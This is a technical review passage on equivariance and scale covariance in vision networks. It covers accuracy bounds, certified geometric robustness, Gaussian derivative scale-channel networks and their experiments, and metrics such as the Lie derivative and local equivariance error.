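*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a minimum error rate. It groups together all images that the transformations turn into one another. An invariant classifier has to give the whole group one label, so it does best by choosing the most common correct label and getting the other images wrong. Adding up these unavoidable errors over all groups gives the minimum. For example, suppose each printed digit makes up a tenth of the images and an upside-down 6 is identical to a 9. A classifier that ignores this rotation must get at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, so its error is at least 10%.

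In an experiment with printed digits, an ordinary convolutional network labelled 95% of the 6s and 96% of the 9s correctly. A network invariant to quarter turns and reflections labelled only 63% and 76% correctly. Its overall accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above the predicted ceiling of 90%, probably because an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the invariant network did better on 6 and 9, but its accuracy on 2 fell from 98.6% to 91.8% because a reflected 2 can look like a 5.

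The accuracy bound can allow for such cases. The classifier can go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, only on images where its own label or the correct label changes. If T changes the correct label of a share λ of the images, the classifier's accuracies on the original and transformed images therefore differ by at most D + λ. With D at 4% and λ at 1%, a classifier that is 90% accurate on the originals is between 85% and 95% accurate on the transformed images.

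Estimating λ takes human judgement. A rescaled photograph of a dog still shows a dog until the animal no longer fits in the frame or covers only a few pixels. Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. They estimated how strong each of eight distortions could be before people became less accurate. None of the eight was a change of size, but the same procedure would work for one. For frost, people's accuracy held until visual change reached 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 for ImageNet photographs, but only until it reached 0.61 for the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10. A range of changes that preserves labels in one collection may therefore not preserve them in another.

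### Sizes between and beyond the tested ones

If a tester measures a disagreement rate of 4% at magnifications of 1.5 and 2, the bound applies only at those two magnifications. Its proof does not rule out a much higher rate at 1.7 or 3. Testing random magnifications between 1 and 2 bounds the average accuracy over that range, but the disagreement rate could still be much higher in part of it. If 4% of the labels change overall, the classifier could be changing every label within a band that covers 4% of the range and none outside it.

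Two doubling tests can limit how many labels quadrupling an image's size could change, but the second test already requires running the model at the quadruple size. If doubling changes 4% of the labels on the original images, and doubling again changes 4% on the doubled images, then quadrupling changes at most 8%. Quadrupling needs no test only if doubling leaves the label of every possible image unchanged.

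To cover all the values in between, a tester needs to know how fast the image or the model's response can change. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, obtain such a guarantee for rotation and rescaling. They start from a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class with the highest average probability. If the leading class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the label cannot change while the image stays within a distance

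R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of pixel values between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues then rotate the image to a finite set of angles and check that the label is the same at all of them. They also calculate an upper limit on how far the image at any angle in the range can be from the nearest tested image. If that limit is smaller than the smallest R, the label is the same at every angle in the range, tested or not. For 30.4% of 500 ImageNet test images, the smoothed classifier was correct and its label was guaranteed to stay the same for all rotations up to 30 degrees either way. For the other images, the classifier may have been wrong, or the label may have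 been stable but the method failed to prove it.

Newer methods also prove properties over continuous ranges of transformations. Because computing the exact set of transformed images is intractable, *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) verifies the network on a larger set that contains it. This set is defined by an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, which vary linearly with the transformation's parameters. If verification succeeds, the property holds for every transformed image, but it may fail only because of the extra images in the larger set. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends this kind of verification from affine warps to homographies, the perspective transformations that relate two views of a flat surface.

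These proofs cover every angle or size in a range, but only for the image being checked, so each new image needs its own calculation. A proof from a network's design, like the one for convolution and shifts, covers all images as long as its assumptions hold.

### Other images and unlisted corruptions

A measured disagreement rate applies only to the population the tester drew the images from. A rate of 4% on daytime street photographs does not limit the rate on photographs taken at night. A network that has merely learned invariance may lose it on different images, as Moskalev and colleagues found when they gradually blended images of digits into pictures of clothing.

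The proof of the accuracy bound doesn't depend on geometry, so the bound also holds for fog or noise, provided people can still see what the picture shows. If adding fog of a given strength changes a classifier's predictions on 30% of images, its accuracy on the foggy images is within 30 percentage points of its accuracy on the clear ones. A tester could calculate this bound for each distortion in ImageNet-C using only the labels for the clear photographs.

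The benchmark's average score does not support such an inference about a distortion missing from the list. A model could average 60% over the 15 listed distortions and score 5% or 90% on a sixteenth. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the 15 by hand. If they had drawn them at random from all the distortions that occur in camera images, the average would at least estimate the expected score on the next draw.

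Theorems about corruptions also require someone to specify the set of corruptions in advance. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) analyses a learner that minimises its worst training error over a given, possibly infinite, set of transformations, assuming that none of them changes the correct label. With enough labelled images, the learner's worst error over those transformations on new images from the same source is close to the lowest that any classifier of its type could achieve. For transformations that act linearly on pixel values, such as rotations, shifts and masks, the theorem requires no more examples than the standard theory does for learning without transformations. But for modern networks that number is usually far too large to be useful.

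Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, state that a classifier's error under an arbitrary shift cannot be bounded without assumptions. Their method uses unlabelled images from the new setting to train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar images and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. The upper limit on the first classifier's error in the new setting is its error on familiar images, plus the increase in disagreement from familiar to new images, plus an allowance for sampling. The limit is valid if the first classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases by no more than its disagreement with the critic. That assumption held in nearly all their experiments, including shifts that reduced a classifier's accuracy by as much as 70%. But because the method needs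 images from the new setting, it cannot give a limit for a corruption that nobody has yet photographed or simulated.

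## Do networks built to be covariant generalise to unseen sizes, warps and motions?

Networks built to be covariant under rescaling keep most of their accuracy at sizes not seen in training, as long as those sizes fall within a range the designer chose in advance. The fullest evidence comes from networks that use Gaussian derivative filters in every layer. The covariance theory for these filters also covers affine warps and relative motion, but the networks implement only covariance under rescaling, so their results don't show whether such networks generalise to unseen warps or motions.

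### How a Gaussian derivative network works

In an ordinary convolutional network, training sets every entry of a small filter separately, for example nine numbers for a filter of 3 × 3 pixels. Enlarging such a filter by a factor of 1.4 is awkward, because the enlarged version doesn't fit the pixel grid. Lindeberg (2020), in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, instead builds each filter from a formula in which the width is a parameter:

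w = σ(C₁∂₁g + C₂∂₂g) + σ²(C₁₁∂₁₁g + 2C₁₂∂₁₂g + C₂₂∂₂₂g).

Here g is a round Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and ∂₁ and ∂₂ are derivatives along the two image axes. Training adjusts only the five weights C. These weights determine the filter's pattern, such as an edge at some angle or a bright spot, while σ determines its size. The factors σ and σ² are the scale normalisation described earlier.

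Perzanowski and Lindeberg stack 18 layers of such filters. After filtering, each layer applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Most layers come in pairs called residual blocks, which compute

ReLU(f + w₂ ∗ ReLU(w₁ ∗ f)),

where f is the block's input and ∗ stands for filtering. The term f on its own is a skip connection. It carries the input past the two filters and makes deep networks easier to train. The filters widen by a fixed ratio from one block to the next. In the network for the most difficult photographs the ratio is 1.32, so the filters in the last layer are about 12 times as wide as those in the first. Early layers can therefore respond to small details and later ones to whole parts of an object.

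One such stack is a scale channel. The network runs six of them on the same image, all with the same weights but with first-layer widths of about 0.35, 0.5, 0.71, 1, 1.41 and 2 pixels. Each channel produces a map of scores for every class. The network reduces each map to a single score by taking the value at the centre, if the object is always centred, or the largest value anywhere. For each class, it then pools the six scores by taking their maximum, their average or their logsumexp (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials), which is a smooth version of the maximum. For two channels with scores of 2 and 4, these give 4, 3 and 4.13 respectively. The class with the highest pooled score becomes the label.

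### Why the covariance survives stacking

If the image doubles in size, a first-layer filter that is twice as wide gives the same response at the corresponding point, by the matching rule for a single filter. After one layer, the channel that starts at σ = 2 therefore holds an exact copy, at twice the size, of what the channel starting at σ = 1 held for the original image. Its filters are also twice as wide as the other channel's in every later layer, so the same argument applies up to the last layer.

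The other operations don't disturb this. A ReLU acts on each point separately, and a skip connection adds two maps that have both doubled. Operations tied to the pixel grid, such as keeping only every second pixel between layers, would disturb it. Lindeberg leaves these out, along with fully connected layers, which give each image position its own weight.

Doubling the image's size thus moves every channel's score two steps along the series of widths. If the series is infinite, the set of scores stays the same, so its maximum does too. Averages and logsumexp also stay the same if the sums converge. The label then doesn't depend on the image's size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg prove that the channels are covariant and the pooled output is invariant for images with any number of dimensions.

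A real network differs from the one in the proof in three ways. First, it has six channels instead of infinitely many, so the matching channel may lie outside its range. Second, its widths are spaced by a factor of √2, so exact matches exist only for size changes by factors of √2, 2 and so on. Third, the filters and images are made of pixels, so even these matches are approximate. Experiments are needed to measure how much these approximations matter.

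### Training at one size and testing at nine

Lindeberg first tried the design, without skip connections, on handwritten digits. He trained networks with eight scale channels on 50,000 digits at size 1, 2 or 4 and tested them at sizes from ½ to 8. For test sizes between 1 and 4, accuracy was similar whichever size he had trained on, and the best accuracies were between 98% and 99%. A network with a single channel did very poorly at sizes far from its training size. The eight-channel networks also failed near the ends of the range. At size 8 part of the digit no longer fitted in the frame, and at size ½ the filters were too narrow for the pixel grid to represent them well.

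Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) moved on to clothing and small photographs in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*. In March 2026 they added the skip connections and a harder set of photographs. They trained each new network at one size (size factor 1) and tested it on nine copies of the test set, at size factors from ½ to 2, each about 1.19 times the one before. Four of the nine factors fall between the sizes for which the channels match exactly. They averaged the results over five training runs for each pooling method.

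On Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing on a black background, the networks averaged 94.3% accuracy at the training size. Accuracy stayed nearly level across the other sizes, except for a small drop at the smallest. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they averaged between 92.2% and 92.5%, depending on the pooling method. That was about seven points above the networks of 2024, and the lead grew to as much as 12 points at the larger sizes, so the new networks were also less sensitive to size.

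STL-10 also shows animals and vehicles, but it has only a few thousand photographs, which are larger (96 × 96 pixels), and the object may be off-centre. Average accuracy at the training size was between 88.2% and 89.5%. Accuracy did not drop between factors 1 and 2 with maximum or logsumexp pooling, and dropped only slightly at factor 2 with average pooling. Below factor 1 it fell steadily, and was 9 to 11.5 points lower at factor ½.

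All nine copies contain the same photographs, so by the accuracy bound from the previous section, halving the photographs must have changed the network's labels for at least 9% of them. An ideal version of the network would have changed none. Perzanowski and Lindeberg suggest two causes. Halving an image leaves a quarter of its pixels, so fine detail disappears. They also filled every test image out to 192 × 192 pixels by mirroring the photograph at its edges. At factor 2 the photograph fills this frame, but at factor ½ it covers only a sixteenth, and the rest consists of reflections. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of lost detail, which would also affect a real animal far from the camera, from that of the reflections, which are an artefact of the test.

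Another of their experiments points to training as a third cause of the drop. They trained a single channel first, copied its weights into all six, and then continued training, keeping the total number of passes through the data about the same. This greatly improved accuracy on the small STL-10 images, especially with maximum pooling. Since the test images were the same as before, missing detail and reflections can't explain the whole drop.

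The networks in these experiments were trained on images at a single size factor, but their designers chose the channel widths to cover the test sizes and selected the architecture partly for its scale generalisation on these datasets. For STL-10, they also let the later layers use the smoothed input as well as its derivatives. This raised accuracy by about 3 points at factor 1 and about 6 points at factor 2, a size not used in training, even though the covariance proof holds equally for both designs.

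### Which channel responds

A flat accuracy curve alone doesn't show that the scale channels work as the theory describes. If they do, doubling the size of the test images should shift the decision to channels with filters twice as wide. Perzanowski and Lindeberg checked this by adding up each channel's contribution to the classifications at each test size and plotting the totals as scale selection histograms.

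On CIFAR-10, the dominant filter width grew in proportion to the image size. This trend was sharp with maximum and logsumexp pooling and more diffuse with average pooling, which draws on every channel. On STL-10, the trend was less sharp and shifted towards narrower filters. The network could use informative details anywhere in these images, and maps of its responses show that it often relied on wheels, heads or paws.

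These histograms are good evidence for the mechanism because accuracy figures alone could not have produced the trend. But they combine many images, so they don't show whether the scores for a particular photograph matched before and after rescaling. A sharper trend also doesn't mean a network is more accurate. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, spread the trend out but usually improved accuracy. Perzanowski and Lindeberg don't report disagreement rates, which would show how many predicted labels changed while accuracy stayed level.

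### Comparisons with other networks

When Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained single-channel versions of their networks, accuracy on all three datasets fell sharply as the test size moved away from the training size. The fall was gentler on STL-10, perhaps because its training photographs already show objects at various sizes. Perzanowski and Lindeberg present these results as a demonstration of how regular networks fail. But the single-channel network still consists of Gaussian derivative filters, so the results measure the benefit of having several channels rather than the performance of an ordinary convolutional network.

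They also compared their networks with DISCO, a 2021 network also designed for covariance under rescaling, whose filters were chosen to keep the covariance error small on a pixel grid. On CIFAR-10, a large version of DISCO with about five times as many parameters was nearly 4 points more accurate than the Gaussian derivative network at the training size. It became less accurate than that network once the size changed by a factor of about √2, and its accuracy collapsed at larger sizes. DISCO also generalised poorly to larger sizes on STL-10.

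Part of this gap may come from the STL-10 test images, which are twice as wide and high as the training images. Cropping them to the training format raised DISCO's accuracy at factor 1 by about 6 points, and the Gaussian derivative network's by about 3. Perzanowski and Lindeberg also tuned their own design more thoroughly, though they tried several other sets of filter sizes for DISCO without meaningful improvement. Enlarging the images inside a small version of DISCO, or reducing its subsampling, sometimes improved its accuracy at small sizes by around 10 points but typically lowered it by about as much at large ones. A design intended to be covariant evidently does not guarantee that the finished network will generalise well across scales.

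On the standard STL-10 test, without any rescaling, the Gaussian derivative network is competitive but not the best:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on standard STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian derivative network, no label smoothing | 2.1 million | 88.05% |
| WideResNet | 11 million | 88.52% |
| Gaussian derivative network, label smoothing | 2.1 million | 89.36% |
| Harmonic WideResNet | 11 million | 90.45% |
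| SESN-B | 11 million | 91.49% |

Both Gaussian derivative entries have a single scale channel, so they lack the invariance to size that the six-channel networks approximate. The table shows that restricting the filters to Gaussian derivatives reduces accuracy only a little for the number of parameters. The table's accuracies can't be compared with the 88.2% to 89.5% on the rescaled set, which is split differently into training and test images. For that set, Perzanowski and Lindeberg also removed about a tenth of the photographs, including most that were blurred, badly lit or largely obscured.

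An independent group, Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), had built a broader test of scale generalisation. *Just a Matter of Scale?* compares nine networks on images of emojis, handwritten digits, traffic signs and objects seen from the air. Every object appears at 48 sizes, from 17 to 64 pixels across. They trained each network on the smallest, middle or largest third of the sizes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained on all 48 sizes.

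Two of the networks, PixelPool and SlicePool, were their own. Both apply a 7 × 7 pixel filter and enlarged copies of it, up to 63 × 63 pixels, with shared weights. PixelPool keeps the strongest response across all filter sizes at each pixel. SlicePool finds the strongest response in the whole image and keeps the full map from the filter size that produced it, so it uses the same filter size for every part of the image.

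Specialised networks could generalise across sizes better than a standard convolutional network, but no network was best throughout, and all lost accuracy when the test sizes were far from the training sizes. Altstidl and colleagues confirmed that the choice of filter copy in their own networks followed the size of the object, so a network can select the right filter size and still lose accuracy. Accuracy was generally high in the control condition, which suggests that built-in covariance helps mainly with sizes missing from the training data.

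Perzanowski and Lindeberg later ran their 2026 network on the traffic signs and aerial objects. Its accuracy changed less with size than that of PixelPool, DISCO and SESN, which were among the best in the earlier comparison. However, Altstidl and colleagues had tried to give their networks similar numbers of parameters, while Perzanowski and Lindeberg chose theirs for the best performance. The two datasets are also very small. They have 16 and 9 classes, with 25 training objects per class.

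The filter shapes are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because SESN's filters, like Gaussian derivatives, are Gaussians multiplied by polynomials. The range of filter sizes may matter more, since SESN covered a twofold range in the 2022 comparison and the six scale channels cover nearly a sixfold one. But widening DISCO's range to fourfold did not improve its results on the other datasets, so range can't be the only cause either.

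### Why straightening a feature map is not enough

A network can also handle changes of size and viewpoint by undoing them. A spatial transformer is a trainable module that estimates a warp from its input and applies it, for example to make every digit upright and a standard size. The module can go at the start of a network, where it warps the image, or further in, where it warps the maps of filter responses.

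Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg prove in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (2020) that warping feature maps does not in general produce invariance. In the earlier worked example, a filter of fixed size gave a response of 0.5 to the original blob and 0.32 to the same blob at twice the size. Shrinking the second map by half puts the response back in the right place, but its value is still 0.32. The filter averaged over a smaller fraction of the enlarged blob, and rearranging its responses can't recover what it would have measured over the same fraction as before.

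Moving the feature map back completely undoes the effect of a shift in the image, because convolution is covariant under shifts, but there is no such general remedy for affine warps. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* gives the full proof and notes that it has implications for other methods that spatially transform feature maps or filters. These include dilated convolutions, which spread a filter's entries apart, and deformable convolutions, which let the network move them. Scale channels avoid the problem because they widen the filters in every layer, starting with the first.

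A spatial transformer that warps the input image can make a network truly invariant, as Lindeberg points out, but the network becomes more complex and may be harder to train. The transformer also has to estimate the right warp. Altstidl and colleagues observe that this estimate comes from another convolutional network, which has the same difficulty with unfamiliar sizes. If that network was trained only on small traffic signs, its design doesn't ensure that it will estimate the size of a large one correctly.

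### Rotations, warps and motion

Perzanowski and Lindeberg state that their network is not affine covariant, because it smooths with round Gaussians. Slanted surfaces require elliptical Gaussians, which Lindeberg mentions as an extension but leaves out of his networks for simplicity.

Adding channels for general warps and motions would take a lot of computation. A change of size has one parameter, so six settings require six channels. A general 2 × 2 warp matrix has four parameters, and six settings for each would require 6⁴ = 1,296 channels. Relative motion adds two components of velocity, and six settings for each of those would multiply the number of channels by 36. A practical network would need a sparser selection of filters or some way of estimating the warp first.

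Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, take a different route for rotations and shifts. They argue that networks with built-in covariance require the designer to specify the transformation mathematically, and they let a network learn the corresponding change in its responses from examples. Their network turns an image x into a list of 70 numbers, f(x), and uses a matrix φ to represent one step of the transformation, such as a turn by 36 degrees. The aim is that

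f(Tᵏx) ≈ φᵏf(x)

for k steps. If the relation holds, a network that has learned φ from small turns can also represent larger ones, by applying φ more often.

During training, the network receives two versions of the same digit, rotated by known angles. It multiplies each code by the inverse of φ as many times as needed to undo the rotation, and learns to make the two results agree. A classifier then learns to identify the digit from the corrected code. At test time the angle is unknown, so the network tries every possible correction, compares the results with stored codes of upright digits, and uses the correction that gives the closest matches.

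Dinh and Deny trained networks on images rotated by up to 72 degrees in either direction and tested them on the full circle. A comparison network without the matrix lost accuracy rapidly outside the training range, while accuracy with the matrix stayed nearly constant. They found the same with shifts. They also trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately, and accuracy remained high on most of the new combinations of the two. Results were similar whether they fixed φ in advance or let the network learn it, assuming only that enough steps lead back to the start.

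The images showed handwritten digits on a random checkerboard. They excluded 9, which resembles an upside-down 6. Shifts wrapped around the edges of the image. The covariance here is learned, so it isn't guaranteed. Dinh and Deny say they don't know how reliably the learned relation holds beyond the training range, where they saw some loss of accuracy. They add that nobody has yet shown that such methods work for unfamiliar transformations on large, complex datasets.

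For motion, Pedersen, Conradt and Lindeberg have extended the theory to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous values (*Covariant spatio-temporal receptive fields for spiking neural networks*, 2025, cited in *Encoding and Decoding Temporal Signals with Spiking Bandpass Wavelets*, 2026). A test like the one for size would involve training a network on clips in which objects cross the image at one velocity, then measuring its accuracy at other velocities.

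None of the experiments on size described above includes such a test, or one that trains on surfaces facing the camera and tests on slanted ones. The evidence for size comes from repeated training runs on digits, clothing, animals, vehicles, traffic signs and aerial objects. Dinh and Deny's evidence for rotation comes from digits, and rotation is the simplest affine warp because it doesn't change the shape of objects in the image. The results for size make it plausible that networks with matched filters for warps and velocities would generalise too, but they can't show how well a network would perform with the many more filters it would need.

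### What resized photographs leave untested

The experiments with scale channels use between 9 and 16 classes and images no larger than 192 × 192 pixels. With a thousand classes, accuracy could fall faster at small sizes than it did on STL-10, which has ten. A network with few classes to separate may recognise a car by its wheels at any size, but with many it might have to tell similar breeds of dog apart by details that disappear when the image shrinks, and covariance can't restore those details.

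Artificial enlargement has the opposite limitation. Software that doubles the size of a photograph interpolates the new pixels and adds no detail, whereas a camera moved to half the distance records texture, lettering and small parts that were invisible before. Lindeberg acknowledges that recognition may have to handle fine structure that is present at one distance and absent at another, and that this goes beyond covariance. Accuracy on STL-10 therefore stayed level between factors 1 and 2 under favourable conditions, though the test was not trivial, since DISCO did poorly in the same range.

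Resizing is also easier to handle than a camera moving towards a scene with depth, where near objects grow faster than distant ones and begin to hide them. Perzanowski and Lindeberg took a first step towards such scenes by having their network output the strongest responses at each position and scale separately, instead of one label for the whole image. They trained it on single garments at one size, then tested it on pictures containing three garments at different sizes. The correct classes were among the strongest responses, and when the garments doubled in size, the sizes the network assigned to them roughly doubled too. They also showed examples from three real photographs containing cats, dogs and a car, but gave no accuracy figures for either experiment.

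They also did not compare their networks with ordinary ones trained with augmentation. They doubt that augmentation would work well over wide ranges of size, but their experiments don't test this. Altstidl and colleagues' control condition suggests that it can work over a nearly fourfold range. A developer who can easily produce rescaled training images needs to know whether built-in covariance gives better accuracy for the same amount of computing, including the extra computing needed to run six channels instead of one.

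## How is covariance measured in other vision models?

Scale channels give a network approximate covariance under rescaling by design, but few deployed vision models have them. Most are convolutional networks or vision transformers, whose design provides at best approximate covariance under shifts. Their response to rescaling, rotation or a new viewpoint depends on their training, so testers have to measure it.

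Even covariance under shifts can fail. A vision transformer attaches information about position to each patch of the image. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this information in the features, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each patch. They used microscope images of uniform materials, which look much the same everywhere. In DINOv2, a linear formula based on a patch's features accounted for at least 80% of the variation in position. Some features rose steadily from one side of the frame to the other whatever the image showed. In a layer that is covariant under shifts, features move with the picture, so no feature could do this. DINOv3, a newer model that encodes only relative positions, had the same kind of positional bias. Several transformers trained with labels or captions had much less of it.

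### Comparing outputs before and after

The simplest method is to sample some transformations and compare the model's outputs before and after each one. For a classifier, this gives the disagreement rate, which is how often the predicted label changes. It takes two runs per image and no access to the model's inner layers. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) used it with shifts of ten pixels in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. The disagreement rate misses every change that leaves the label the same, such as a fall in the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55, although a slightly larger shift might change the label. A variant called effective invariance also takes the classifier's confidence into account.

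For inner layers, the tester can measure a distance instead:

average of ‖T′⁻¹f(Tx) − f(x)‖ over k sampled transformations T.

Here T′⁻¹ undoes the prescribed change in the response. Gruver and colleagues sampled shifts of up to five pixels either way, including fractions of a pixel. *REViT-v2* (2026) describes a transformer designed for covariance under rotations and reflections, and tests it with a similar distance after the first layer and just before classification. The tested network had random, untrained parameters, which isolates what the design contributes, but a trained copy could have a larger or smaller error.

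A distance also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying a layer's output by ten and dividing by ten in the next layer leaves the model's answers unchanged, but makes the first layer's distance ten times as large. To compare layers of different sizes, the tester must also choose whether to divide the distance by the number of values, N, or by √N. If one layer has 64 times as many values as another, switching divisors changes the ratio of their errors by a factor of eight. Gruver and colleagues found that this choice could radically change which layers seemed to cause the most error.

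### Aliasing and whole-pixel shifts

The choice of transformations matters too, because shifts by whole pixels can hide aliasing. A row of eight pixels can represent waves of up to four cycles. A wave of six cycles, sampled at those eight pixels, has the values

1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0,

which are also the values of a two-cycle wave. On this grid, a frequency n between 4 and 8 appears as n − 8, so six cycles appear as −2. The minus sign means that the false wave moves in the wrong direction when the true one shifts.

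A network can create frequencies too high for its sampling grid. For example, a three-cycle wave fits on the grid, but a layer that squares each value turns it into a constant plus a six-cycle wave, since cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ. Six cycles are too many for the grid, so the next layer receives that component as two cycles. A ReLU also creates a six-cycle component, along with others.

If the original wave is shifted half a pixel to the right, the six-cycle component takes the repeating values −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71. A real two-cycle wave shifted by half a pixel would give 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, so every value has the wrong sign. After a shift of one whole pixel, both waves give 0, 1, 0, −1, and the error is zero. An operation that treats each pixel separately always passes a whole-pixel test, however much aliasing it causes.

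Whole-pixel shifts can detect aliasing in a network that lowers its resolution between layers, although Gruver and colleagues write that such shifts miss it completely. If a layer keeps every second pixel, moving its input by one pixel moves its output by half a pixel, so a one-pixel test can detect the aliasing but a two-pixel test can't. In a network that halves its resolution five times, the last feature map moves by a whole pixel only when the image moves by 32 pixels.

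They also derive the size of the error. For a shift along one axis at rate v,

squared error = (2πv)² Σ Hₙ² (Alias(n) − n)²,

where Hₙ is the strength of the n-cycle wave and Alias(n) is the frequency at which it appears. Waves that fit on the grid contribute nothing. The six-cycle wave contributes in proportion to (−2 − 6)² = 64.

### Local equivariance error

Gruver and colleagues prefer a measure based on extremely small transformations, which include fractional shifts and so expose aliasing. They transform the image by an amount t, run the model, undo the prescribed change in the output, and compute how fast the result changes at t = 0:

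ℒf(x) = d/dt [T′ₜ⁻¹ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0.

This is the Lie derivative of the model. The local equivariance error, or LEE, is its average squared size per output value:

LEE = average over images of ‖ℒf(x)‖² / (number of output values).

For a classifier's probabilities, T′ does nothing, so the Lie derivative is the rate at which the probabilities change as the image is transformed. Suppose turning a photograph by one degree lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises that of "wolf" from 0.10 to 0.12. If these are the only two classes and t is in degrees, the photograph contributes about (0.02² + 0.02²)/2 = 0.0004. Software for training networks can compute the derivative automatically, so the tester doesn't have to choose a step size.

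If the Lie derivative is zero for every image and every basic direction of change, the model is exactly covariant under all transformations that small steps can reach. In practice, LEE is measured on a sample of images and only for very small transformations, so a small LEE doesn't rule out a large error after a 30-degree turn or on other kinds of images. Gruver and colleagues found that the error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike either.

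The Lie derivative also makes it possible to divide the error between layers. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

ℒ(f∘h)(x) = (ℒf)(h(x)) + df · (ℒh)(x),

where df is the matrix that describes how small changes in f's input affect its output. The error after both layers is f's own error plus h's error as amplified or reduced by f. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term for each layer of the whole network. These terms can partly cancel, so the sizes of the contributions may add up to more than the total error.

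Because computing every term exactly would be slow, Gruver and colleagues estimated each term's size from 100 random combinations of the outputs and averaged the results over 20 ImageNet images. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from lowering the resolution and from nonlinear operations such as the ReLU. In transformers, the largest share came from cutting the image into patches, and the rest was spread evenly over the nonlinear layers. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and rescaling, which suggests a common cause, probably aliasing.

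The method takes little enough computation that Gruver and colleagues could apply it to 410 trained classifiers. They found that covariance error tended to fall as accuracy rose. Convolution is meant to make networks covariant under shifts, but at the same accuracy, convolutional networks were no more covariant under shifts than transformers, so the type of network is a poor guide to how covariant a model is.

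LEE can mislead when the tester assumes the wrong T′. Schlesinger and colleagues computed a version of LEE for four networks that process sets of points, dividing the size of the derivative by the size of the features. A network that was exactly covariant under rotation got the worst score, 1.00, because its features changed by a different rule from the one assumed. An untrained network got the best score, 0.25, because its features hardly responded to the input.

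A low LEE for the whole network can also hide errors in the part that matters. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) adapts LEE to networks that separate the instruments in a music recording. The raw value varied with the scale of the output, so the paper divides by that scale. Even then, networks with lower error lost more quality at unfamiliar sampling rates. Lower error went with smaller losses, as expected, only when it was measured in the component that assigns parts of the sound to each instrument.

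### Estimating the rule from data

When T′ is unknown for a layer, a tester can estimate it. Lenc and Vedaldi do this by looking for a simple map that works for all images. Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) applied this approach to DINOv2 in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*.

They rendered a scanned three-dimensional object, such as a toy rabbit, on a black background, and made 3,000 pairs of pictures for each transformation. For each picture they took the 768 numbers with which DINOv2 summarises the whole image. They then used 80% of the pairs to fit

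z′ ≈ Wz + b,

where z and z′ are the summaries before and after the transformation, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. They scored the fit on the remaining pairs by

R² = 1 − Σ‖z′ − ẑ′‖² / Σ‖z′ − z̄′‖²,

where ẑ′ is the prediction and z̄′ is the average summary of the transformed pictures. A score of 1 means that the map predicts every summary exactly. A score of 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. They also fitted a length-preserving map, which can only rotate or reflect the space of features.

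| Transformation | R², general linear map | R², length-preserving map |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift, 10 pixels | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Horizontal shift, 50 pixels | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal shift, 30 pixels each way | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| Rotation in the image plane, 30° | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rotation in the image plane, 90° | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Rotation out of the plane (Y axis), 30° | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Rotation out of the plane (Y axis), 90° | 0.27 | −0.25 |
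| Rotation out of the plane (X axis), 30° | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Rotation out of the plane (X axis), 90° | 0.35 | −0.04 |

DINOv2's summary thus follows a linear rule fairly well for shifts, less well for rotations in the image plane, and poorly when the object turns to show another side. It isn't invariant to these changes either, since an invariant summary would score 1 with a map that changes nothing. The results for turning objects are poor even though each test used a single kind of object. Fitting one map for all objects would be harder, because a front view doesn't determine what the back looks like.

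The negative scores for rotation out of the plane show only that length-preserving maps fail. Lyu and colleagues take them as proof that no valid linear map exists, but length-preserving maps also fail for the diagonal shift, where a general linear map reaches 0.71. The results for general maps do rule out an exact linear rule, since 2,400 training pairs would be enough to find one. Their scores may still understate how well an approximate linear rule could fit, because each predicted number depends on 769 fitted parameters.

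Under a correct rule, applying the map for 30 degrees twice must also give the same result as applying the map for 60 degrees once. In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues fitted maps to single steps and then applied them in sequences of up to 20. After five steps, the maps failed to predict 9% of the variation for shifts and 60% for three-dimensional rotations. After 20 steps, those figures were 19% and 75%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the maps and data were different.

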